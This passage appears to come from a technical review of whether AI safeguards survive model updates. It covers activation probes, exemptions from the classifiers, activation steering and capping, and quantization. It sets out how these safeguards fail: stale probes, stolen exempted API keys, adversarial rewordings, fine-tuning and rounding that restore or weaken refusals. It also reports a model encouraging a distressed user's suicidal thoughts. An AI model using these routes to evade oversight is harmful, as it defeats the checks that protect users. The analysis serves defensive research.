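The classifier's protection also depends on the software that calls it. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. In the 2025 report, Anthropic treats an outage that lets harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

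### A probe on a new model

A probe can go out of date when the provider retrains its model. In a cascade, an outdated probe that gives harmful exchanges low scores also keeps them from reaching the external classifier, even if that classifier would have caught them.

The provider can avoid this by training a new probe for each new model. Anthropic's research probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, and its production probe used those of Sonnet 4.5. In its main experiments, neither company ran an old probe unchanged on a later Claude or Gemini model, which would be the most useful test here. Few such tests exist for any model, and the ones below use open models with at most 32 billion weights.

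Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models but not the probes. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar-sounding safe ones. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

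Quantization alone rarely did much damage, and none of 840 quantization tests left a probe unusable. Fine-tuning was far more harmful. Duan used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the LoRA tests, and in about 14% it ended below 0.70, which Duan had set in advance as the limit of usefulness. Fine-tuning a model after quantizing it was even worse, causing large drops in 54% of tests. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights and not from how the provider runs them.

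Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests for the personal-information probe, 36% for the harmful-request probe and 8% for the probe that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

A small drop in AUC can hide a larger practical loss. The harmful-request probe's AUC typically fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate typically fell by ten percentage points. Even a 1% rate is too high for hosted services, because it would mean 100,000 false alarms in ten million harmless exchanges. They need a lower false-alarm rate than Duan measured.

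When Duan trained new probes on the changed models, they typically recovered 98% of the performance the outdated probes had lost, which means the information was still present but had moved. Duan also repaired the original probes without labeled data, by running the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it in a set of 216 tests. The standard was fairly lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70.

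Tsatsos (2026) reached a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained to chat, then ran each probe unchanged on two of its base model's successors. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. On the main test set, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

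The probes still worked even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe measures activations along a fixed direction. A 35° rotation alone would leave 82% of the original separation along that direction (the cosine of 35° is 0.82), which can be enough for most unsafe prompts to score higher than most safe ones. In the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation.

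The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos's main test set, XSTest, is also the source of the prompts for Duan's most stable probe. It pairs safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, and both researchers found that probes for this distinction usually still work after retraining. Duan's other probes degraded most. On a second test set, Tsatsos's probes also kept their accuracy after the change of model, but they flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful and weren't, so a probe can remain as accurate as before an update and still have all its original faults.

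Another possible reason is that the researchers measured activations at different positions. Duan used only the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their later versions and found that probes for a text's authorship changed little over the text but transferred only partly at the position where the answer forms. Authorship is not a safety property, so this is only weak evidence for this explanation.

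AUC also doesn't show whether a probe's threshold still works after a model update. It measures whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, whereas a live system compares each score with a fixed threshold. If an update shifts every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but the probe may flag many more harmless prompts if scores rise or miss attacks if they fall. A provider that reuses a probe should therefore at least reset its threshold on the new model.

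Some researchers are trying to make probes portable between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how far its activations lie from those of a fixed set of several hundred example texts. An old probe can run on a new model once that model has processed the same examples, even if the two models have different numbers of layers. In a test of detecting unsafe exchanges, AUC was 0.949 on the original model and 0.864 on a different one. These probes also held up better than standard ones after updates to the same model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead gives each model an adapter that translates its activations into a shared format. On the four models used to build that format, a single set of probes did as well as probes trained for each model separately.

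### Exempted customers and cloud resale

Anthropic's customers can't switch off either safeguard themselves, but they can ask for an exemption. Under arrangements published in May 2025, Anthropic lets some customers use models without the classifiers' restrictions after manually checking that the customers are legitimate, have followed its policies and keep their systems secure. It continues to monitor them and can turn the classifiers back on if it sees signs of misuse.

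The exemptions have since become more finely graded. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, has three tiers for security work:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply as well as organizations.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, for up to 75 approved users.
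- **Specialized Access** covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

The program relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a security firm in the highest tier is still subject to the biology safeguards. Anthropic prohibits some activities in all tiers, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. An exemption normally covers a company's internal work, and using it for clients requires separate approval. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

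An exemption also gives attackers a reason to steal API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. A key stolen from an exempted customer may carry the exemption. Anthropic's 2025 report lists this as one way an attacker might get around the classifiers, and says that the company pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys. In the cyber program, customers who use API keys must replace them at least every seven days.

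Cloud resale raises a different problem, because another company runs the service that customers use to reach the model. A text classifier can run on separate computers, but a probe needs the activations as the model produces them, so it has to run alongside the model in the cloud company's data center. Anthropic said in 2025 documents that its real-time classifiers are "consistent across environments", including those of third parties, while the offline monitoring it does afterward has some technical differences. It keeps the detailed evidence for third-party platforms confidential. More recently, Anthropic has said that its policies for a group of models that includes Claude Mythos 5 "follow the model" onto third-party clouds.

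Clouds differ in what happens after the classifiers flag a request, though the classifiers may well block the same requests on all of them. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires such review, so for now only Bedrock customers with an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rules can join.

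Anthropic can also have a cloud company withdraw a model altogether. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud division announced on June 12, 2026, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US government directive on export controls. The models had been available there for three days.

Google's position is less clear. Kramár and colleagues write only that the company has deployed its probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini". That wording presumably includes Google's own apps, but it doesn't show whether the probes also check requests businesses send through Google's cloud, or whether Google exempts any customers.

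## Activation steering, applied live or written into the weights

Steering, unlike a probe, changes a model's activations. Engineers can do this live, with software that acts each time the model runs, or edit the weights so that the model produces the changed activations itself. Later training can cancel the edit's effect.

### Finding and applying a direction

Suppose an engineer wants a model to give shorter answers. The engineer collects some prompts that ask for brief answers and some that invite long ones, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token of each prompt. The difference between the two averages gives the steering direction:

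v = mean activation on brief prompts − mean activation on long prompts

d = v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, gives the unit direction d, which has length 1. In a toy model with two activations, the averages might be (5, 6) and (2, 2). Then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and d is (0.6, 0.8). Averaging cancels out much of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the subject. If the two sets also differ in an unintended way, such as politeness, d will include that difference too.

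The simplest way to steer live is to add a fixed multiple of d to the activations at every token:

h′ = h + c d

Here h is the original list of activations, c sets the strength of the push, and the later layers use h′ instead of h. Because the push is fixed, it affects every token, even in conversations where the model was already behaving well.

### Activation capping

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a live safeguard that acts only when a model's activations leave their usual range. It addresses persona drift, in which a chat model stops answering as the helpful assistant it was trained to be and takes on another character. Users can cause this deliberately with role-play prompts, but it also happens in ordinary conversations. In simulated chats, models stayed close to the assistant character during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like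 conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one chat, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

To find the direction, the researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, and another model discarded the answers that didn't fit the role. The assistant axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average across the roles it fully adopted. Activation capping then sets a minimum for the activations along this axis:

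h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, v is the axis scaled to length 1. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v, and τ is the minimum allowed projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 7, the formula leaves h unchanged.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 answers, which is roughly where the average assistant answer falls. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

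The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Without steering, these succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Even a 60% reduction from a success rate of 80% would leave 32% of the jailbreaks working, so capping would have to supplement other safeguards. The researchers also chose the layers and the minimum using results on these tests, so capping may do somewhat worse on new prompts.

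When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model recognized the signs of distress and suggested connecting with other people. The replay reused the user's original messages, although a real person would probably have replied differently to the better answers. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier or reasoning models, and they describe using capping in a real product as an open challenge.

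### Storing amplification in the weights

Amplification increases whatever component the activations already have along d:

h′ = h + a d(dᵀh)

The product dᵀh is the projection of h onto d, and a is the strength. With a = 0.5, the projection grows by half. Unlike capping, this operation can be stored in the weights. Part of a layer multiplies an input z by a matrix of weights W, so h = Wz. Substituting this gives

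h + a d(dᵀh) = Wz + a ddᵀWz = (W + a ddᵀW)z

An engineer can therefore calculate W + a ddᵀW once and save it in place of W. The model then needs no special software or extra computation. A real model has many matrices that add to the same running total of activations, and the engineer can edit each one this way.

In the toy model, d is (0.6, 0.8) and W has rows (2, 3) and (1, −1). For the input z = (1, 1), the output h is (5, 0), and its projection onto d is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Live amplification with a = 0.5 adds 0.5 × 3 × d = (0.9, 1.2) to h, so the result is (5.9, 1.2).

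To store the same change in the weights, the engineer first calculates ddᵀ, whose rows are (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by W and then by 0.5 gives the rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4). Adding these to W gives new weights with the rows (2.6, 3.3) and (1.8, −0.6). For z = (1, 1), the new weights also produce (5.9, 1.2). The two methods agree for every input. For z = (1, −1), for example, both give (−0.7, 2.4).

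W can't store a constant offset. Suppose the engineer wants to add (0.9, 1.2) to every output. A change to the matrix that adds this amount for the input (1, 1) would add twice as much for (2, 2) and nothing for (0, 0). Some layers also add a stored list of constants, called a bias, which could hold the offset, but many language models, including Llama, have no bias in these layers. W can't store capping either, because capping changes only the activations below the minimum, while a fixed matrix applies the same multiplication to every input.

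Amplification has no effect on an activation with no component along d, so it strengthens a behavior only where the model already shows some sign of it.

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) used a variant to strengthen refusals. The researchers estimated a safety direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then edited the weights to add that direction in proportion to the average of a layer's outputs, not to the existing projection. Refusals of harmful requests rose in all nine safety-trained models they tested. In Yi-6B-Chat, for example, they rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. The side effects were largest in the smallest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B's compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

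### What ordinary fine-tuning does to a stored edit

People who download an open model often fine-tune it for their own work. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether steering written into the weights survives this. They made two kinds of edit to five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, one amplifying brevity and the other suppressing refusals. They then fine-tuned each edited model in two ways, updating all of its weights.

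For supervised fine-tuning they used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that 0.1% of its answers are refusals, which would be about 260 examples. For reinforcement learning they used prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. The researchers measured refusals on 100 harmful prompts and the length of brief answers on 300 others, then calculated how much of each edit's effect remained:

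share kept = (original − after fine-tuning) / (original − after edit)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 96% of the harmful prompts, 1% after the edit and 51% after supervised fine-tuning. The edit therefore kept (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 47%, of its effect. A share above 100% means the effect grew during fine-tuning, and a negative share means the behavior went slightly past its original level.

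| Model | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, reinforcement | Brevity edit, supervised | Brevity edit, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Average | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

On average, the refusal edit lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 61%, while reinforcement learning left it at 7%. The brevity edit shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. Answers averaged 69 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning.

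The 73% average for brevity is misleading because the three Llama models kept the whole effect and the other two lost most or all of it. Qwen3's result looks worse than it is, since its brief answers were only 31 tokens long to begin with and fine-tuning lengthened the edited model's answers by about 10 tokens.

Glass and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning on unedited models, whose answers then averaged 96 tokens. This suggests that the edit, rather than the training, explains most of the edited models' brevity. The researchers report no such comparison of answer length after supervised fine-tuning, which may itself have shortened some models' answers.

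They attribute the overall pattern to how strongly the training data opposed each edit. The supervised data contained direct examples of refusing, but few examples that contradicted brevity. If they are right, a few hundred examples among a quarter of a million were enough to bring back most of the refusals.

### How behavior returns while the edit stays

The behavior returned after fine-tuning even though the edit remained almost entirely in place. Glass and colleagues measured how far the weights had returned to their original strength along the steering direction. They had recovered 0.4% of what the edit changed on average, and no more than 2% in any run. Measured across the entire edited matrices, fine-tuning had canceled 0.09% of the edit on average and at most 0.79%. Models whose behavior returned more did not show significantly more recovery in their weights.

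Fine-tuning changed the weights nearly three times as much along the steering direction as along a random one, but mostly in ways that didn't undo the edit.

As a simplified example, suppose the later layers shorten an answer according to the sum p + q, where p is the projection onto the brevity direction and q is the projection onto another direction. The edit raises p from 3 to 4.5. If fine-tuning on long answers then lowers q by 1.5, the sum and the answer length return to their original values, although the weights still amplify p. In a real model, fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights, so many different changes could offset the edit.

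Glass and colleagues didn't determine in which of these ways their models recovered the behavior. They suspect the original direction may no longer control it, in which case steering along that direction again would do little, but they didn't test this. Finding the edit intact in a model's file therefore doesn't prove that it still works, so someone has to test the model's behavior after each round of training.

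The experiment tests how well an editing method persists and is only indirect evidence about safety patches. The refusal edit suppressed a safe behavior that the original training had taught, and restoring that behavior through fine-tuning may have been easier than teaching a new one. An edit that strengthens refusals would face different pressure, perhaps from the many examples of helpful compliance in ordinary training data, and might last for more or less time.

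The results also don't show that reinforcement learning damages edits less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two setups used different data and settings. Varying the share of opposing examples would be the best test of the researchers' explanation, but they didn't do this. They updated all the weights, which they consider the worst case for an edit, whereas many customers train only a small set of additional weights.

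Glass and colleagues prefer live steering where a provider controls the software, because the provider can recalculate the direction after each round of fine-tuning. A developer that releases open weights can't count on users running its software, so an edit stored in the weights may be the only steering that reaches them. The edit would still offer little protection against someone who deliberately fine-tunes the model to remove it.

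### Side effects

Steering a model toward one behavior usually changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models toward about 50 behaviors each and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per steered behavior. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the strongest in one model exceeded one point.

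The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects, partly because steering toward one behavior can affect a second differently from how steering toward the second affects the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict its effect on refusals, so low similarity does not show that a steering change is safe. Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast from the unsteered model's activations, which correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged.

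Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can weaken its trained-in safety, even though its weights stay the same. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five methods of doing this on four models. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests. But all four became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed. Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered safely in 55% of jailbreak tests. Steering lowered that rate by 19 to 30 percentage points, depending on the method.

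*Steering Externalities* (2026) describes similar safety losses from steering meant to produce structured formats such as JSON, a goal with no obvious connection to safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering's effects on jailbreak success grow with model size, and that steering can also increase refusals of harmless requests.

Steering only when necessary reduces some of these side effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed push with two methods that, like capping, change only the tokens whose projection falls below a threshold. All three made models more honest or compassionate when a system prompt told them to be the opposite. The fixed push lowered scores on three tests of general ability and made long conversations more repetitive,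 while the threshold methods mostly avoided both problems. One threshold method still reduced Llama's abilities when steering toward honesty, because many ordinary prompts fell near or below the threshold.

### Reliability

Small changes in wording can make a steering direction fail. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, steered five models on yes-or-no questions about their personas, then replaced words or altered letters while roughly preserving the meaning. In the worst setting, a measure of how often steering still moved the answer the intended way fell by 64%. Altering the questions used to choose the steering layer also moved the apparent best layer by as many as 17 positions. An automated search selected these rewordings because they defeated the steering, so ordinary typos would presumably do less damage, but a safeguard also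 has to withstand people who search for weaknesses.

A model can also return to its original task while the steering is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models off topic and found that Llama 3.3 70B recovered partway through its answer in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for smaller models. Such recovery could protect against malicious steering, but it could also undermine a safety patch. At 3.8% it is a minor problem for now, but it may be worth checking for in even larger models, since the 70B model recovered more often than the smaller ones.

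Some apparent directions may not be real. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction behind a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons its answer when a user objects. It found convincing candidates in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, but none passed validation. A later study of eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found one that emerged in larger models. The trend with size is uncertain in the Llama family, because Meta made the two smaller models from the largest one and they may have inherited some of its structure.

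### Moving a direction to another model

When a provider updates a model, it can keep the old steering direction, translate it, or calculate a new one. Herbster and colleagues give the most encouraging evidence for keeping it. They took an honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to a version later fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had made the model less honest in general. With the better of their two threshold methods, the fine-tuned version's score on an honesty benchmark rose from 46.2% to 79.4%. The same method had brought the original model to 81.2%, so the direction lost very little of its effect.

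Steering directions may transfer less well after more extensive retraining. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for cognitive biases controlled an ordinary chat model but did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests, however, still worked on such models. Probing requires only a detectable difference in the activations, while steering also requires the later layers to respond to a change as they did before retraining.

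Models of different sizes usually can't share a direction without translation, because their activations are lists of different lengths. For example, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights have 2,048 and 3,072 activations per layer. Their activations are still organized similarly, scoring up to 0.91 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, according to the forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*. Small models from different families scored only about 0.2.

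Researchers translate directions from one model to another by fitting a map between the two models' activations. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used such maps to transfer steering for refusing harmful requests. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), directions translated with the best-performing type of map scored 5.6 points lower on average than those calculated in the model itself. But in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a language-steering direction for Bulgarian had 1% accuracy when moved from a Gemma model with 9 billion weights to one with 2 billion, compared with 31% for a direction calculated in the smaller model. More common languages generally transferred better.

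For a provider with access to both models, calculating a new direction is probably easier than translating the old one. Abu Shairah and colleagues needed only 50 pairs of requests, and Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios. Most of the work would be choosing the layer and strength again and testing for side effects, and a translated direction would need those steps too.

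## What quantization does to safeguards

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights in January 2025. DeepSeek used more than one layer of restrictions to keep R1 from discussing subjects that are politically sensitive in China. In the company's own app, users saw answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests begin to appear and then be replaced by an apology, which is typical of an output filter. People who ran the weights on other computers did not have that filter but still got refusals, because DeepSeek had also trained restrictions into the weights. These restrictions serve censorship rather than safety, but developers train both kinds of refusal in similar ways, so R1 is a useful case for studying how long trained refusals last.

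### Restrictions that came back in R1-1776

*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger R1's restrictions. The researchers ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where DeepSeek's app filter doesn't apply. V3 still refused some prompts, mostly about Tiananmen Square, and answered others with stock praise of China. It did both much less often than R1, but the comparison favors V3 because the researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect on R1.

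Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, retrained R1 to answer such questions and called the result R1-1776. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a version with 70 billion weights. Meta made the original model, Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it to reason like R1, and Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's version to remove the restrictions.

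The researchers used an automated search to find topics that each model refuses. They then had the model write six requests about each topic and counted the topic as refused if the model declined at least half the time. Llama answered questions on Chinese political topics, while DeepSeek's version refused them. Perplexity's version refused ten groups of topics at 8 bits per weight, including human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic, and Taiwan and Tibet, but refused none of them at 16 bits. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit model described the protests, while the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and apologized, as DeepSeek's version often does.

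Perplexity's customers had the same problem. The company had evaluated the 16-bit model during development, but one of its engineers confirmed that its API was serving the quantized version. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

In this case quantization brought refusals back, apparently because the last stage of training had removed them. If that stage had instead taught a model to refuse requests about weapons, the same effect would weaken those refusals.

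### How rounding can undo training

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarser scale. If training moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the scale has steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost.

Some small changes survive rounding. A move from 0.34 to 0.36 crosses the midpoint between the steps at 0.3 and 0.4, so rounding turns a change of 0.02 into a change of 0.1. If the weights are spread evenly along the scale, one in five changes of this size crosses a midpoint and becomes five times larger, and rounding erases the rest. The average change may come out about right, but the pattern that training produced across many weights becomes much noisier.

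In the simplest method, the size of the steps depends on the largest weight in a group:

Δ = max |w| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ)

N is the number of bits, Δ is the step and Q(w) is the quantized weight. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits. At 8 bits, 0.31 and 0.33 round to 0.3125 and 0.33125, which preserves nearly all of the change.

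In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six methods of unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to make a model forget particular material, in this case BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods also trained the model to keep its other knowledge. After unlearning with those four, the models retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget. Quantizing the models to 4 bits raised that to 83%.

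Quantization to 4 bits largely reversed one of these methods. On a measure of how closely the model could continue passages from the novels, unlearning lowered the score from 99.8 to 13.0, and 4-bit quantization raised it to 75.6. The original model scored 85.3 at 4 bits, so the quantized model recited almost as much as it would have without unlearning. At 8 bits, the unlearned model scored 12.4, about the same as at full precision. More sophisticated 4-bit quantization methods gave much the same results as simple rounding.

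Unlearning is especially vulnerable because it changes the weights so little. To avoid damaging the model's other abilities, developers use a low learning rate, which limits how far each training step moves the weights. In three common tests of unlearning, the peak rate was 0.00001 or lower, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B. One of the two methods that made no effort to preserve other knowledge withstood 4-bit rounding, but only because it had ruined the model.

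Zhang and colleagues also tried to make unlearning last by using a higher learning rate and changing only the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted material. This worked well with one unlearning method. Its recitation score had previously jumped from 3.2 to 66.0 when the model was quantized to 4 bits, but now stayed at zero. With another method, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers say their approach is very sensitive to its settings.

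A comparison model, fine-tuned without the novels' text, had a recitation score of 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits. Rounding can cancel a recent change to the weights, but this model had no earlier knowledge of the text to recover.

The R1-1776 result is harder to explain this way, because the restrictions returned at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues saw little effect. Perplexity's retraining may have moved the weights even less than unlearning does. A few unusually large weights could also have made the rounding steps coarser. In the example above, a largest weight of 12.8 instead of 0.8 would give a step of 0.1 even at 8 bits. Rager and colleagues didn't compare the weights, so rounding is a plausible but unproven cause of what they saw.

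Quantization may also weaken refusals by adding noise, without returning the model to an earlier state. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) left the weights of Llama 3 8B unchanged and added random noise to its activations, about a tenth as large as their normal variation. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test rose from 10.7% to 25.7%. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised it to 21.0%, and quantizing both weights and activations to 4 bits raised it to 25.7%, the same as the noise did.

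### When quality holds and refusals fall

People who quantize a model often check only that it still writes well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether that check reveals anything about safety. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six open models with 1 to about 7 billion weights. Six combinations served as baselines for the other 45.

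Most of the combinations use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. It comes in several levels of precision, each named with a digit that is roughly the number of bits per weight. The rest use AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that run sample texts through the model to decide how to round its weights.

Kadadekar looked for cases in which a model's quality was no more than 2 percentage points below its baseline but its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine cases qualified, with refusals falling by 12 to 68 points. A tenth narrowly missed because its quality fell by 2.1 points. The study included only eleven AWQ or GPTQ checkpoints, and seven of them were among the nine cases.

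| Format | Combinations tested | Quality held, refusals fell | Rejected after safety checks | Largest change in refusals (points, AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

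The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B in GPTQ format. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, rose by 8.5. Someone checking only quality would have thought quantization had improved the model. Two checkpoints of another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both quality and safety. These failures are less worrying because an ordinary quality check would catch them.

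No single quality measure could replace a safety test. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

GGUF versions at 5 bits or more changed little. At about 4 bits, refusals changed by at most 2.7 points in Q4_K_M but by more than 50 in the worst AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints, so the number of bits can't be the whole explanation. Q4_K_M stores some weights at higher precision, which may account for part of the difference. Kadadekar also ran the GGUF files in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints, so some of the gap could come from the software.

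The size of the losses depends on how one counts refusals. The 68-point figure comes from the study's direct safety scores, while labels from an AI judge, Gemma 3 12B, show no loss above 51.4 points in any GPTQ checkpoint. Those labels also show no change above 8.2 points in Q3_K_S, although one checkpoint in that format is among the nine. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them and did not change the status of the nine cases or the near miss, but no humans checked the labels.

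Kadadekar, an independent researcher, is the study's only author and tested small models. In the Llama family, the 1-billion-weight model lost 62 and 68 points under the two 4-bit methods, while the 3-billion-weight model lost 23 and 21. If larger models generally lose less, these figures would overstate the danger for a model with 70 billion weights or more. However, the R1-1776 case is a reason not to assume that size is enough protection.

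*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, a model about as large as the biggest ones in this study. Before quantization, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After AWQ quantization, it complied with 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. The 4-bit version's score on a test of general conversation fell only slightly, from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10.

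They also tested three methods that fine-tune the model as part of quantizing it. With harmless training data, compliance was between 16.9% and 42.3% at 4 bits and nearly as high at 8 bits. Rounding should do much less damage at 8 bits, so the fine-tuning probably caused much of the loss of safety. When the training data consisted of ten harmful examples, compliance exceeded 70% with all three methods. Someone who downloads a quantized model usually can't tell what data was used to quantize it.

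### Repairs

Chen and colleagues developed Q-resafe to repair a model after quantization. They give the same prompts to the full-precision model and the quantized one, then train the quantized model to prefer the full-precision model's answers. This training changes only the weights estimated to matter most for safety, based on how strongly each one affects the model's answers.

In Llama 2 7B at 4 bits, Q-resafe reduced compliance with harmful requests from 42.2% to 1.8% by updating the top 60% of weights, which is not a small patch. This took 1.2 hours of processor time. Updating all the weights took 2.1 hours and reduced compliance to 1.6%, while updating only the top 20% left it at 13.9%. The repair was less complete at very low precision, with 12.4% compliance at 2 bits.

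Instead of repairing a quantized model, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed what the quantization process tries to preserve. Standard methods try to keep the quantized model's outputs close to those of the full-precision model. The researchers' alignment-aware method does this too, but also pushes the outputs away from those of the base model, which has had no safety training:

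loss = distance from the safe model − α × distance from the base model

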